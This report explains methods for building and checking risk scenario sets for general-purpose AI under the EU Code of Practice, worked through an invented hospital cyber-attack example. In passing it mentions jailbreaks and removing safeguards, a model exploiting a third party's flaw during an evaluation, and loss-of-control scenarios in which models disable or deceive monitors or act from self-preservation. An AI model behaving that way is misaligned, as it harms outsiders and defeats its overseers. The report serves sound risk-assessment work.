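# Stress-Testing Risk Scenarios for General-Purpose AI: Methods and Tests of Comprehensiveness

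## Risk scenarios, stress tests and the demand for complete sets

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The same model may write software for a bank, answer patients' questions in a clinic's app and handle complaints for a shop. The company that develops the model and makes it available is called its provider. A fault or dangerous capability in the model can affect every product that depends on it at once, so the EU's AI Act places extra duties on the providers of the most capable models.

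Those duties concern what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) explains the term more loosely as the risks from the most advanced models. In law, a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that deals with these risks, wrote that they had assumed some 5 to 15 providers would fall under the duties. They also warned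 that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

A provider under these duties has to write down how its model could cause harm. A risk scenario is a description of a sequence of events that leads from a model's existence or use to a stated harm. The scenario set is all the risk scenarios that one risk assessment relies on. In a stress test, people work through a severe but plausible scenario to see whether safeguards and responses would work.

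The calculations will use an invented case, the hospital example. Criminals use an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to attack a regional hospital network, and the network stays down for more than 72 hours.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that a Society for Risk Analysis committee spent four years trying to define "risk" before recommending that each author choose a definition and explain it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), engineers who worked on nuclear safety, put scenarios at the centre of their definition. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they proposed that analysing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen.

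One answer to all three is a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩, in which sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each sᵢ stands for a category of events. In a reactor, for example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Kaplan and Garrick asked that the categories not overlap, so that no event is counted twice.

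For the hospital example a very short set might look like this. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Length of outage | Probability of an outage at least this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals get in with a stolen staff password; the hospital restores its systems from backups | 2.0% | 24 hours | 2.6% |
| The agent finds an unpatched server and the criminals encrypt the patient records | 0.5% | 96 hours | 0.6% |
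| As above, and the agent deletes the backups too | 0.1% | 240 hours | 0.1% |

The rows run from the mildest outcome to the worst, and the last column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom. Plotting that column against the damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. They preferred it to the common formula "probability times consequence", which equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The first two rows of the table have the same product, 0.48 hours of outage a year, yet a hospital can postpone operations for one day far more easily than for four.

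Suppose the table is missing a row because nobody thought that criminals could also get in through the firm that maintains the hospital's scanners. The analyst reads off a 0.6% yearly chance of an outage longer than 72 hours, but the true figure is higher by the probability of such an outage through the scanner route. Every omission makes the total too low, because no scenario has a negative probability, whereas errors in the listed probabilities may go either way and partly cancel.

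Kaplan and Garrick used an example to show how much a risk estimate depends on what the estimator knows. Some people in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man didn't know this, so if asked whether it was risky to reach in for his mail, he would have said of course not.

Kaplan and Garrick were also replying to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants. These critics worried about scenarios the analysts had not thought of. They argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, so no amount of care could make the results trustworthy. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point about the method but rejected the inference that nobody should build reactors. They argued that any alternative to building reactors also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete in the same way.

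The reply is sound, but it does not show that the gaps in the scenarios are equally large for both options. A provider choosing between releasing a much more capable model and keeping its old one on the market has some record of incidents and misuse for the old model, and very little for the new one. The scenarios that nobody has described therefore probably matter more for the option of releasing the new model. Incompleteness cannot settle the decision, but it may count more against one option than the other.

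Kaplan and Garrick made the list logically complete by adding a residual category for all the scenarios that nobody has described. In his later talk, Kaplan explained that they had put a small "c", for "complete", after the closing bracket of the set to express the wish to know "all the possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones". Those are two quite different demands, and it matters which one a provider has to meet.

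### Completeness and comprehensiveness

Specialists in nuclear waste disposal have had to take the difference seriously. A repository for spent fuel must stay safe for many thousands of years, or a million in some analyses. No experiment can run that long, so the safety case rests on scenarios. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, reviewed how analysts had built these scenarios in fourteen assessments from nine countries.

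A complete set contains every possible scenario. Tosoni and colleagues identify two steps at which this is hard to achieve. Analysts first list the factors that can change how the repository evolves, such as the climate, the flow of groundwater or the state of the metal canisters. Some in the field think nobody can list every relevant factor. Analysts then combine the states of the factors into scenarios, and a complete set would contain every combination. The review's teaching example has just twelve factors, but if each could take only three states, there would be 3^12, or 531,441, combinations, even ignoring the order in which the changes happen. With enough computing power, analysts can sometimes cover all the combinations of the factors they have listed, but computing power can't supply a factor missing from the list.

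Comprehensiveness is a weaker requirement than completeness, since the set needs only enough scenarios to support a sound judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. A comprehensive list of factors includes all those that significantly influence the outcome. For the scenarios themselves, Tosoni and colleagues found no accepted interpretation. Analysts commonly wrote that they had examined all the "relevant" scenarios, without saying whether a scenario is relevant because it is probable, because it is harmful or for some other reason. This ambiguity has practical consequences, as when the Finnish nuclear regulator remarked that the approach to scenarios for the repository planned at Olkiluoto might not be fully comprehensive.

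The hospital example shows how completeness differs from comprehensiveness. Suppose the decision-maker accepts at most a 1% chance per year of an outage longer than 72 hours (again an illustrative number). The three listed scenarios give 0.6%. If the overlooked scanner route adds 0.1 percentage points, the total is 0.7% and the decision doesn't change, so the set was comprehensive although incomplete. If the scanner route adds 0.5 points, the total is 1.1%, and omitting that one scenario has led to the wrong decision.

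To tell which of these cases applies, an analyst has to know something about the scenario that nobody listed. Comprehensiveness is easier to reach than completeness, but it may not be much easier to verify. Tosoni and colleagues accept that analysts can work only with the factors and scenarios they can conceive of, and that nobody can check either property against reality as a whole. A claim that a set is comprehensive is therefore a judgement, which evidence can support more or less strongly.

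They suggest calling a set comprehensive when it covers every scenario that violates a performance target. In a repository, these targets are physical limits. For instance, the clay around the canisters should stay between −4 °C and 100 °C. A scenario that meets every target poses no threat. This definition only partly applies to AI. A general-purpose model has no such predefined limits, so somebody must first decide which harms count as violations and how large they must be. Unlike groundwater, criminals also study the barriers and look for ways around them. When a hospital closes the attack routes on its provider's list, attackers have a reason to look for one that isn't on the list.

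### Three activities called stress-testing

People who work on AI use the term "stress-testing" for three activities, and good results in one of them say little about the others.

The most familiar kind of stress test is attacking a model with hard inputs. Testers write prompts designed to get round the model's refusals (jailbreaks), or retrain the model on data chosen to remove its safeguards. In the hospital example, they would try to make the model produce working intrusion code. If they fail after a serious effort, that is evidence about the model and its filters, but not about whether the hospital's backups work.

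In an older sense, stress testing means testing safeguards and institutions against a scenario. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), an overview of scenario methods in climate, energy and law, describes it as using extreme scenarios to assess the effects of unlikely, high-impact events. In disaster planning, experts often build the scenarios and present them to decision-makers, who have to assess the effects and propose countermeasures. This approach is common in planning for nuclear accidents. In the hospital scenario, the provider's monitoring staff, the hospital's technicians and the ambulance service would go through the 72 hours together and work out who notices the attack first, who can cut off the agent's account, and where the ambulances go in the meantime.

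The third activity is testing the scenario set itself. Reviewers look for something missing from the list that would change the verdict. The Finnish regulator's remark about Olkiluoto was a finding of this kind. The hospital and the provider might pass every exercise they are given even though nobody has listed the scanner route.

The methods described below test safeguards and institutions against scenarios, and also test the scenario sets themselves. Attacks on the model provide evidence for both kinds of test, for instance on how often a filter fails.

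### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers that sign the Code of Practice use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's text sets out a sequence of steps called Measures, five of which relate to scenarios.

Measure 2.1 prescribes a structured process for identifying risks. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It has to take into account, among other things, serious incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models. It then analyses the nature and the sources of each risk. An appendix names 37 possible sources, from offensive cyber capabilities to the number of users, and presents them as a non-exhaustive list. Whatever this process turns up, the provider must also examine four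 risks that the Code specifies itself:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions

Under Measure 2.2, which is a single sentence, the provider develops "appropriate" scenarios for each risk it has identified. "Appropriate" applies to the number of scenarios and their level of detail.

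Measure 3.2 requires the provider to evaluate the model, and part of the testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's capabilities and properties that nobody designed. This is the Code's clearest demand that a provider look for what it has not already thought of. But because the testing examines the model, it might reveal that an agent can chain together small software flaws in a way its developers had not foreseen, but not that a maintenance firm has a permanent connection to a hospital's scanners.

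Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which the Code defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. The modelling must build on the scenarios from Measure 2.2, so a pathway missing from those scenarios is likely to be missing from the modelling too. Measure 7.2 governs part of the report that the provider sends to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the provider has grounds to revise the report.

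Of the five, Measure 7.2 comes closest to testing the scenario set, because it requires the provider to consider how its own case could fail. But the same people will usually write both the case and the list of conditions, so they may well fail to foresee the same things in both.

Under the European Commission's text, a thin scenario set can also weaken the tests of a model and, in some cases, help to excuse the provider from them. Evaluators trying to draw out a model's full capabilities must at least match the skill of the misusers relevant to the scenario, so if the scenarios feature only amateurs, the evaluators can stop at an amateur's level of effort. A provider can qualify for lighter duties on a new model by showing that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, and one condition is that the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario.

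Yet the Measures do not specify how to tell whether a set is comprehensive. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, by the state of the art or by something newer. It defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept as best. *The Scenario Culture* reports that a common piece of advice is to use no more than three to five scenarios, to avoid confusion, and a provider with four scenarios for cyber-attacks could cite it. The advice suits planning workshops, where the aim is insight. It was never a standard for deciding that a risk is acceptable, but nothing in Measure 2.2 rules out using it as one. The Code requires providers to add a safety margin for the uncertainties of the assessment, and a generous margin could compensate for some missing scenarios, but the Code does not specify how large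 the margin should be for that purpose.

There is a reasonable case for this looseness. Methods are changing quickly, the Code has to fit risks as different as bioweapons and mass manipulation, and a fixed number of scenarios would encourage providers to write that many and stop. The drawback is that providers set the standard they are judged by. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that the resulting evaluations are hard to compare. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Deciding when to stop looking for scenarios is surely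 a similar choice.

### Guidance since August 2026

The experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended that the AI Office supplement it with continuing guidance on how to comply. The need for guidance became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one group of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market.

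Since then, the Office has published mostly on related questions. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, its report of 3 August on a meeting with the Code's signatories covered the use of data from real-world operation in risk assessment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. An earlier meeting with signatories was more relevant. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation.

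As of early December 2026, the Office appears to have published no guidance on when a scenario set is comprehensive, though it may have advised providers privately in its informal dialogues with them. A standard may yet come from technical work that the Office has commissioned. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini will model the risks of AI-assisted cyber-attacks for the Office and design methods for checking compliance. If those methods include a criterion for coverage, cyber-attacks could become the first of the four specified risks to have one.

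## Deriving scenarios from a model of the system

Even without an official criterion for coverage, a provider can make its scenario set easier to check by deriving the scenarios from a written model of the system rather than collecting whatever its experts think of. Analysts set the boundary of the assessment, list the factors inside it, map how those factors influence one another, and generate scenarios from the map. If a scenario turns out to be missing, a reviewer can trace the omission to a specific step.

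Tosoni and colleagues describe the last three of these steps for nuclear waste repositories. Defining the system's boundary takes more care for AI than for a repository, because a repository stays in one place and has no customers.

### Step 1: fixing the boundary

The boundary is a written statement of what the assessment covers. A narrow boundary can make an unchanged model look safer. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, see this danger in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To keep the argument manageable, assessors may choose a context narrower than the one in which people will use the system.

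Analysts have to decide which versions of an AI model to include, since customers retrain models, connect them to new tools and keep using old versions. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* presumes that minor changes of this kind leave a model at the same risk level, so they don't require a new report. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but several minor changes can add up to a major one.

Analysts also have to decide which misusers to consider. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists the assumptions this involves, which cover the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, the attackers' level (from novices to the most advanced and persistent groups), the vulnerabilities in scope and the attackers' intentions.

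Providers can easily leave out internal use, because they may think harm starts at release. In August, Maundrill (2026) reported in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* that one of Meta's models had exploited a third party's security flaw during an evaluation, the latest in a series of similar incidents. A boundary that starts at release would exclude all of these incidents from the assessment, even though outsiders bore the consequences.

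The time horizon affects which harms can appear in the scenarios. A one-year horizon suits the hospital example, where the tolerance is a yearly probability, but it works poorly for gradual harms. If doctors slowly lose the ability to work without an AI assistant, there may be no single year in which anything looks like an event.

For the hospital example, suppose the analysts include the current model, the previous version and any stolen copy of either. They also include paying customers, people using stolen accounts and the provider's own tests. The horizon is one year, and the harm is an outage of more than 72 hours. This scope excludes theft of patient records without an outage. The analysts should record that exclusion and the reason for it, so that readers can later distinguish it from an oversight.

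### Step 2: listing and screening the factors

Repository analysts sort their factors into features, events and processes. A feature is a lasting property of the system, an event happens at a particular time, and a process continues over a long period. Sorting helps because people asked to imagine a disaster will probably name events first.

| Type | In a repository | For a general-purpose AI model |
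|---|---|---|
| Feature | The density of the clay around the canisters | The model can run commands on other computers; the hospital keeps its backups on its main network |
| Event | An earthquake | Somebody publishes a new jailbreak; the provider retires an old version |
| Process | Corrosion of the canisters | Criminals learn from failed attempts; hospital staff lose their practice with paper records |

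The list usually comes from expert workshops. According to Tosoni and colleagues, the experts compile a first version, then screen, sort and verify it, in varying order. Repeating the exercise with people from more disciplines may lengthen the list, but another round may add little because many workshop methods favour consensus over diversity.

Screening means removing factors that need no further analysis. Analysts usually remove a factor because it is too improbable, its effect is too small, or the regulator has excluded it. Removing a factor for its small effect is risky at this stage because analysts are judging each factor alone, before they have mapped what it acts on. For example, staff being out of practice with paper records may seem trivial while the computers work, but on the third day of an outage it may determine how many patients the hospital can treat. It is safer to record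 why each factor was removed and to review the removed factors after step 3.

Published taxonomies of risk can reveal whole areas that a workshop has skipped. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) searched three academic databases and selected 86 of the 1,781 documents they found. From those 86, they identified 13 categories of systemic risk, including loss of control, security, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. They also listed 50 sources of risk, such as unclear responsibility for harm and the speed at which AI systems operate.

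For each of the 13 categories, a provider can write down either a scenario or a reason for having none. In the hospital example, the category for failures of governance might lead the provider to ask who has the authority to cut off the agent's account at night, a useful factor that technicians might not have raised.

The taxonomy is useful mainly as a prompt. Its security category covers cyber warfare, arms races and geopolitical instability, but doesn't specify events in the detail a scenario needs, such as who attacks which server. The search covered only English-language academic sources, so it could find only risks that academics had already described in English. Uuk and colleagues recorded these risks without judging whether they were plausible, so the number of papers behind a category doesn't indicate its importance. A scenario set that covers all 13 categories has been checked against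 the literature of 2024, which is worth doing but doesn't show that the set is comprehensive.

Suppose the hospital analysts keep five factors after screening, each with three states. Real factors rarely have exactly three states, but assuming so simplifies the arithmetic.

| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Criminals' skill | amateur; experienced; professional |
| Provider's safeguards | they block the agent; the criminals get round them; the criminals run a copy without them |
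| Way in | stolen staff password; unpatched server; infected email attachment |
| Detection by the hospital | within an hour; within a day; only when systems fail |
| Backups | restorable within a day; intact but slow to restore; deleted |

### Step 3: mapping the influences

Analysts map how the listed factors affect one another, because the list alone does not show this. In an influence diagram, each factor is a node and each influence is an arrow. An interaction matrix holds the same information in a grid, where the cell in row i and column j describes how factor i affects factor j. Tosoni and colleagues regard this step as the link between the list and the scenarios, but say that relatively few authors in the repository field have stressed it. Analysts who have the map are less likely to forget a factor or an interaction when they write scenarios.

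Here is a matrix for the hospital example. Each row describes what a factor does to the factors in the columns.

| | Skill | Safeguards | Way in | Detection | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | – | Skilled criminals get round them more often | | Skilled criminals hide their traces | |
| **Safeguards** | | – | Without them, the agent can probe servers freely | | |
| **Way in** | | | – | A login with a real password looks normal | |
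| **Detection** | | The provider tightens them after an alert | | – | Late detection gives the agent time to delete them |
| **Backups** | | | | | – |

The analysts have to consider each of the grid's 20 off-diagonal cells, and they have filled six. By leaving a cell empty, they claim there is no influence worth modelling, and a reviewer can challenge that claim. For example, the bottom row is empty, but criminals who learn that a hospital has excellent backups may threaten to publish patient records instead.

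The matrix also contains a loop. Weak safeguards open more ways in, the way in affects how soon the hospital notices, and an alert from the hospital leads the provider to tighten its safeguards. Repositories have such loops too. For example, groundwater flow changes the temperature of the clay, which in turn changes the flow. The tree used in the next step cannot represent loops directly.

Analysts can gauge the strength of an arrow by asking how much the probabilities in one factor shift when the other changes state. If late detection is almost equally likely for all three ways in, they can drop that arrow. (Putting numbers on the branches is part of running a scenario.)

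### Step 4: generating scenarios forward and backward

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event and branches at each later point where something could go either way. Each complete path through the tree is a scenario. In the hospital example, the tree might start when the agent begins to probe the hospital's network. The analysts then ask whether the provider blocks the account, whether the hospital notices within an hour, and whether it can restore its backups within a day. Three yes-or-no questions would give eight paths, but blocking the account ends the sequence, so the tree has five.

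Event trees are good at showing what safeguards do in sequence but weaker where events repeat or change order. For example, criminals whose account the provider has blocked can open another and start again, but the tree ends at the block. An event tree also can't include anything that follows from an initiating event nobody listed.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analysts place the harm at the top and ask what would have to be true for it to happen, joining the causes with AND and OR. Let T be an outage of more than 72 hours. The causes are a stolen password (P), an unpatched server (U), a failure to stop the agent in time (D), deleted backups (B) and backups that take more than 72 hours to restore (R). A small tree is then:

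T = (P or U) and D and (B or R)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations that are each just sufficient to cause the harm: PDB, PDR, UDB and UDR. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, and each is the outline of a scenario. Adding a third way in, through the firm that maintains the scanners, would give six. Nothing in the tree shows that this third way is missing, because the formula is consistent without it.

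Work on cyber-attacks often starts from the harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically begin with the most severe outcomes, drawing on precedents such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. This focuses effort on the outcomes that matter most. But analysts build fault trees only for the harms they have thought to start from, and precedents favour harms that have already occurred.

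Both trees came from engineering, where a system consists of parts with known ways of failing. Wisakanto and colleagues give two reasons why the trees fit AI poorly. First, nobody can yet break a modern model down into components and combine their failure rates, as engineers can with generators and electrical transformers. Second, a model can fail, or reach its goal, in new ways that were not on the diagram. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

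System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts from how a system is controlled instead of how it fails. First, analysts state the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. Third, they ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out what might lead someone to give an unsafe instruction or keep a safe one from taking effect.

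The third step uses a fixed set of questions about how an instruction can be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. In the hospital example, if the technicians never give the instruction "disconnect the network", the agent spreads. If they give it and then keep the network off for four days because nobody can confirm that the agent has gone, the hospital has an outage of more than 72 hours even though all its backups are intact. The small fault tree above omits this scenario, in which no part has failed and everyone has acted cautiously.

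STPA also has blind spots. It will not examine the maintenance firm's instructions if the firm is missing from the control diagram. The method gives no probabilities, and on a large system it can identify hundreds of unsafe instructions without indicating which ones matter. Attackers are also hard to represent because they are not part of the intended control structure.

Meta uses a related idea for loss of control, though without STPA's formal steps. Its framework names two controls that must not fail: the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation. It doesn't try to list the catastrophes that could follow if people lost control of a model, many of which may be unforeseeable. In one scenario, for instance, the model disables its monitors, and in another it adapts its behaviour so that they notice nothing. Meta argues that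 many routes to catastrophe pass through the same few failures, so watching those failures covers routes that nobody has described. This is an advantage over listing harms one by one, but it holds only for routes that pass through those failures, and Meta chose these two controls partly because it can identify and measure how they might fail.

### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering practice of tracing how accidents unfold and estimating their likelihood and severity. The nuclear and space industries use it widely. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it to AI. Their method covers most of the procedure above and includes a spreadsheet workbook to guide assessors.

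Wisakanto and colleagues start from a taxonomy of "aspects" with four main categories. Three cover sources of risk: the model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that allow it to act. The fourth covers the areas of life where harm occurs. These categories divide further, down to individual hazards, for five levels in all. They aim for broad coverage only at the upper levels. The hazards at the lowest level are examples, and assessors must add those that fit their own system.

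Assessors go through the taxonomy one aspect at a time, with three kinds of analysis to help them find hazards.

In bottleneck analysis, assessors raise one aspect of the system to its highest plausible level and hold everything else constant. For example, an agent might know a great deal about computer security but be unable to run commands on other machines. With that one added affordance, it could break into those machines itself instead of only advising someone else. Assessors look for thresholds like this, where an increase in one aspect makes a new kind of harm possible.

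Competence-incompetence analysis distinguishes harm caused by an AI system succeeding at something unwanted from harm caused by it failing at something wanted. The hospital example so far concerns competence, because the agent is good at breaking in. Considering incompetence adds a scenario without criminals, in which the hospital's own AI agent deletes the backups while tidying up storage. The two can also combine. For example, an agent that plans well but understands side effects poorly might crash the patient records system while trying only to copy the records.

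Aspect interaction analysis looks at pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together than apart. Combinations of three or more soon become too many to work through, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest drawing these larger combinations from known and imagined threats instead.

The assessors then turn each hazard into a pathway. A pathway starts from an aspect of the model and a hazard close to it, passes through intermediate steps, and ends in a hazard to society and the area of life it harms. Assessors can trace it forward with event trees or backward with fault trees, and use one direction to look for gaps in the other. They also have a list of "propagation operators", the mechanisms by which a risk spreads or changes between steps. One is correlation, where many organisations depend on similar systems and fail together. In the hospital example, neighbouring hospitals might be down too,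 leaving the ambulances with nowhere to go. Assessors can get new scenarios from old ones with little effort by asking at every step how such mechanisms might apply.

For each scenario, the assessors choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and the workbook converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. They record their evidence, their assumptions and how sensitive the result is to them. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that remains. The summary shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects.

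Wisakanto and colleagues choose the maximum so that mild scenarios cannot dilute a severe one, as they would in an average. However, the maximum doesn't account for the combined risk of several scenarios. Two separate scenarios with a yearly probability of 0.6% each would together exceed the 1% tolerance in the hospital example, although neither does alone. The workbook also counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader can notice the problem, but a provider that compares only the maximum with its risk tolerance will miss it.

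The method favours breadth over depth, on the view that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems the right priority for building a scenario set, but it is less clear how much breadth assessors achieve in practice. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made categories may anchor assessors' thinking and that the deeper versions take substantial time and expertise. Experts in risk assessment reviewed the framework and liked how it breaks up scenarios, but studies of how well it covers hazards have yet to be done. The framework also has no general rule for when to stop. Assessors decide by their own standard whether they have sampled each aspect enough and write down why, which is more than the Code of Practice requires.

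### When several AI systems interact

The hospital example has one agent, but a hospital, its suppliers and its attackers might all be using agents by now. Harm can then arise even if each agent behaves well when examined alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from interaction and cannot be deduced from the individual components.

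They explore such behaviour through two scenarios. The first is a smart grid, an electricity network in which AI agents trade and manage power. Patterns in this scenario include herding, where agents move together and make the market unstable, and tacit collusion, where agents could keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Agents may also develop forms of communication that nobody designed. In the second scenario, which concerns social welfare, interacting agents could end up scoring people implicitly.

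Herding could occur in the hospital example if ten hospitals each used an agent to redirect ambulances when beds run short. When one hospital can no longer take patients, the other agents all receive the same figures and send their patients to the same emptiest ward, which overflows within an hour. Each agent's decision would look sensible if tested alone. To generate such scenarios, analysts need to include as factors the number of agents, whether they run on the same model and what information they share. They also need to extend the system's boundary beyond the provider's own product. A provider can fairly object that it doesn't know what other companies' agents do, but it could still assume many copies of its own.

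Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, built scenarios of this kind for testing models. They describe loss of control using three factors: misaligned motives (five, such as self-preservation), dangerous capabilities (three, such as cyber-attacks) and ways of evading monitoring (five, such as deception). Each scenario combines one item from each factor. Half of the 20 scenarios involve several AI systems. In five of these, a model undermines its rivals, and in the other five, models cooperate to get round constraints that none could easily overcome alone.

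Choosing one item from each factor gives 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 possible combinations, of which the set's 20 scenarios cover at most 20. Huang and colleagues wrote 20 test cases for each scenario, 400 in all. The cases within a scenario differ only in surface details, so the 400 cases contain at most 20 pathways. A reviewer assessing coverage should count the pathways.

### Pruning the hospital example

The five hospital factors give 3^5 = 243 combinations. That is too many to write up or rehearse, so the analysts apply four rules in turn to remove those that seem impossible or too mild to cause an outage of more than 72 hours.

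| Rule | Struck out | Left | How the rule could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the safeguards block the agent, no harm follows | 81 | 162 | The criminals finish by hand, using what the agent had already found |
| Amateurs can't obtain a copy without safeguards | 27 | 135 | Somebody publishes one online |
| If the hospital notices within an hour, the outage is short | 45 | 90 | The technicians switch off the network and keep it off for four days |
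| If the hospital can restore its backups within a day, the outage is short | 30 | 60 | The backups contain the criminals' software, so restoring them lets the agent back in |

The remaining 60 combinations come from five pairings of skill and safeguards, three ways in, two states of detection and two states of the backups. The five pairings make little difference to what happens once the agent is inside the hospital, though they affect how likely it is. The analysts therefore merge the pairings and write up 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 scenarios.

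All four rules sound reasonable, but each could remove something important. The third excludes 45 combinations based on a single sentence, and the STPA example showed how that sentence could be false. The second may be true on the day of the assessment but false a month later, so it needs an expiry date. Merging can hide differences in the consequences for a region, even when the events inside each hospital are the same. Professionals may pick one hospital, while thousands of amateurs with the same agent may attack dozens at once.

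Pruning is therefore safest when each rule includes a mechanism that others can try to refute. An easy check is to give an outsider a random sample of the removed combinations and ask for a believable story in which the outage still lasts more than 72 hours. One such story is enough to reopen the rule that removed the combination. However, this check can't find the route through the maintenance firm, because none of the 243 combinations included it.

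### What a published scenario looks like

Providers publish far less detail than this. Meta's framework is among the more explicit. It works backward from an outcome to the scenarios that could produce it, and then to the capabilities a model would need. Meta announced the current version, Version 2, on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The framework's first cyber entry, condensed, is as follows.

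| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome (Cyber 1) | The model substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, a cyber-attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Threat scenario (TS.1.1) | The model substantially contributes to a break-in at an organisation with security typical of its kind, for example to demand a ransom or steal vital trade secrets. The attackers chain several techniques together, at significantly less cost or in less time than they could without such AI |
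| Examples of enabling capabilities | Running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms; writing targeted phishing messages on a massive scale; creating malware that evades common detection tools; mapping complex networks much faster than a professional |

The entry is specific enough to guide tests of a model, since each capability suggests something to measure. It is closer to a family of scenarios than a single one. Meta withholds the individual steps while it works out how to balance transparency and security. This is reasonable, since a full attack plan could help attackers, but outsiders can't tell from the entry whether Meta has considered a break-in through a supplier.

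Meta also publishes the criteria that form its boundary. An outcome must meet all four:

- Someone can identify a causal pathway to it and define a scenario along that pathway that testers can simulate.
- Its effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.
- Its effects would be immediate, or inevitable for lack of a feasible remedy.

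Under these criteria, the hospital example might well fall outside the framework. Criminals already shut down hospitals without AI, so the attack would count only if the model made it much cheaper, faster or larger. An attack on a single regional network may also be too small to count as a catastrophe. Dozens of separate attacks like this could together do catastrophic damage, even if each was too small to count on its own.

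The fourth criterion excludes even more. Meta's framework leaves out harms that unfold gradually or that people could partly repair, whereas Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks from AI tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. Meta calls the harms it leaves out serious and handles them through other processes. In a footnote, it admits that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. If Meta published a list of the scenarios it did anticipate but excluded, with its reasons, an outside reviewer could assess those exclusions.

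## Finding scenarios that existing lists leave out

Further analysis of the 243 combinations in the hospital example won't reveal the scanner route, because the maintenance firm isn't among the factors. Somebody has to think of that route, and a provider can organise a search for missing scenarios instead of relying on chance.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed method for finding scenarios that existing lists leave out. One group writes precise stories about catastrophes that have not happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge and price risks, estimates how probable each story is and how much damage it would do. The method has no results so far, and Carpenter and colleagues write that the best way to find out whether it has any value is to try it.

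### Three classes of event

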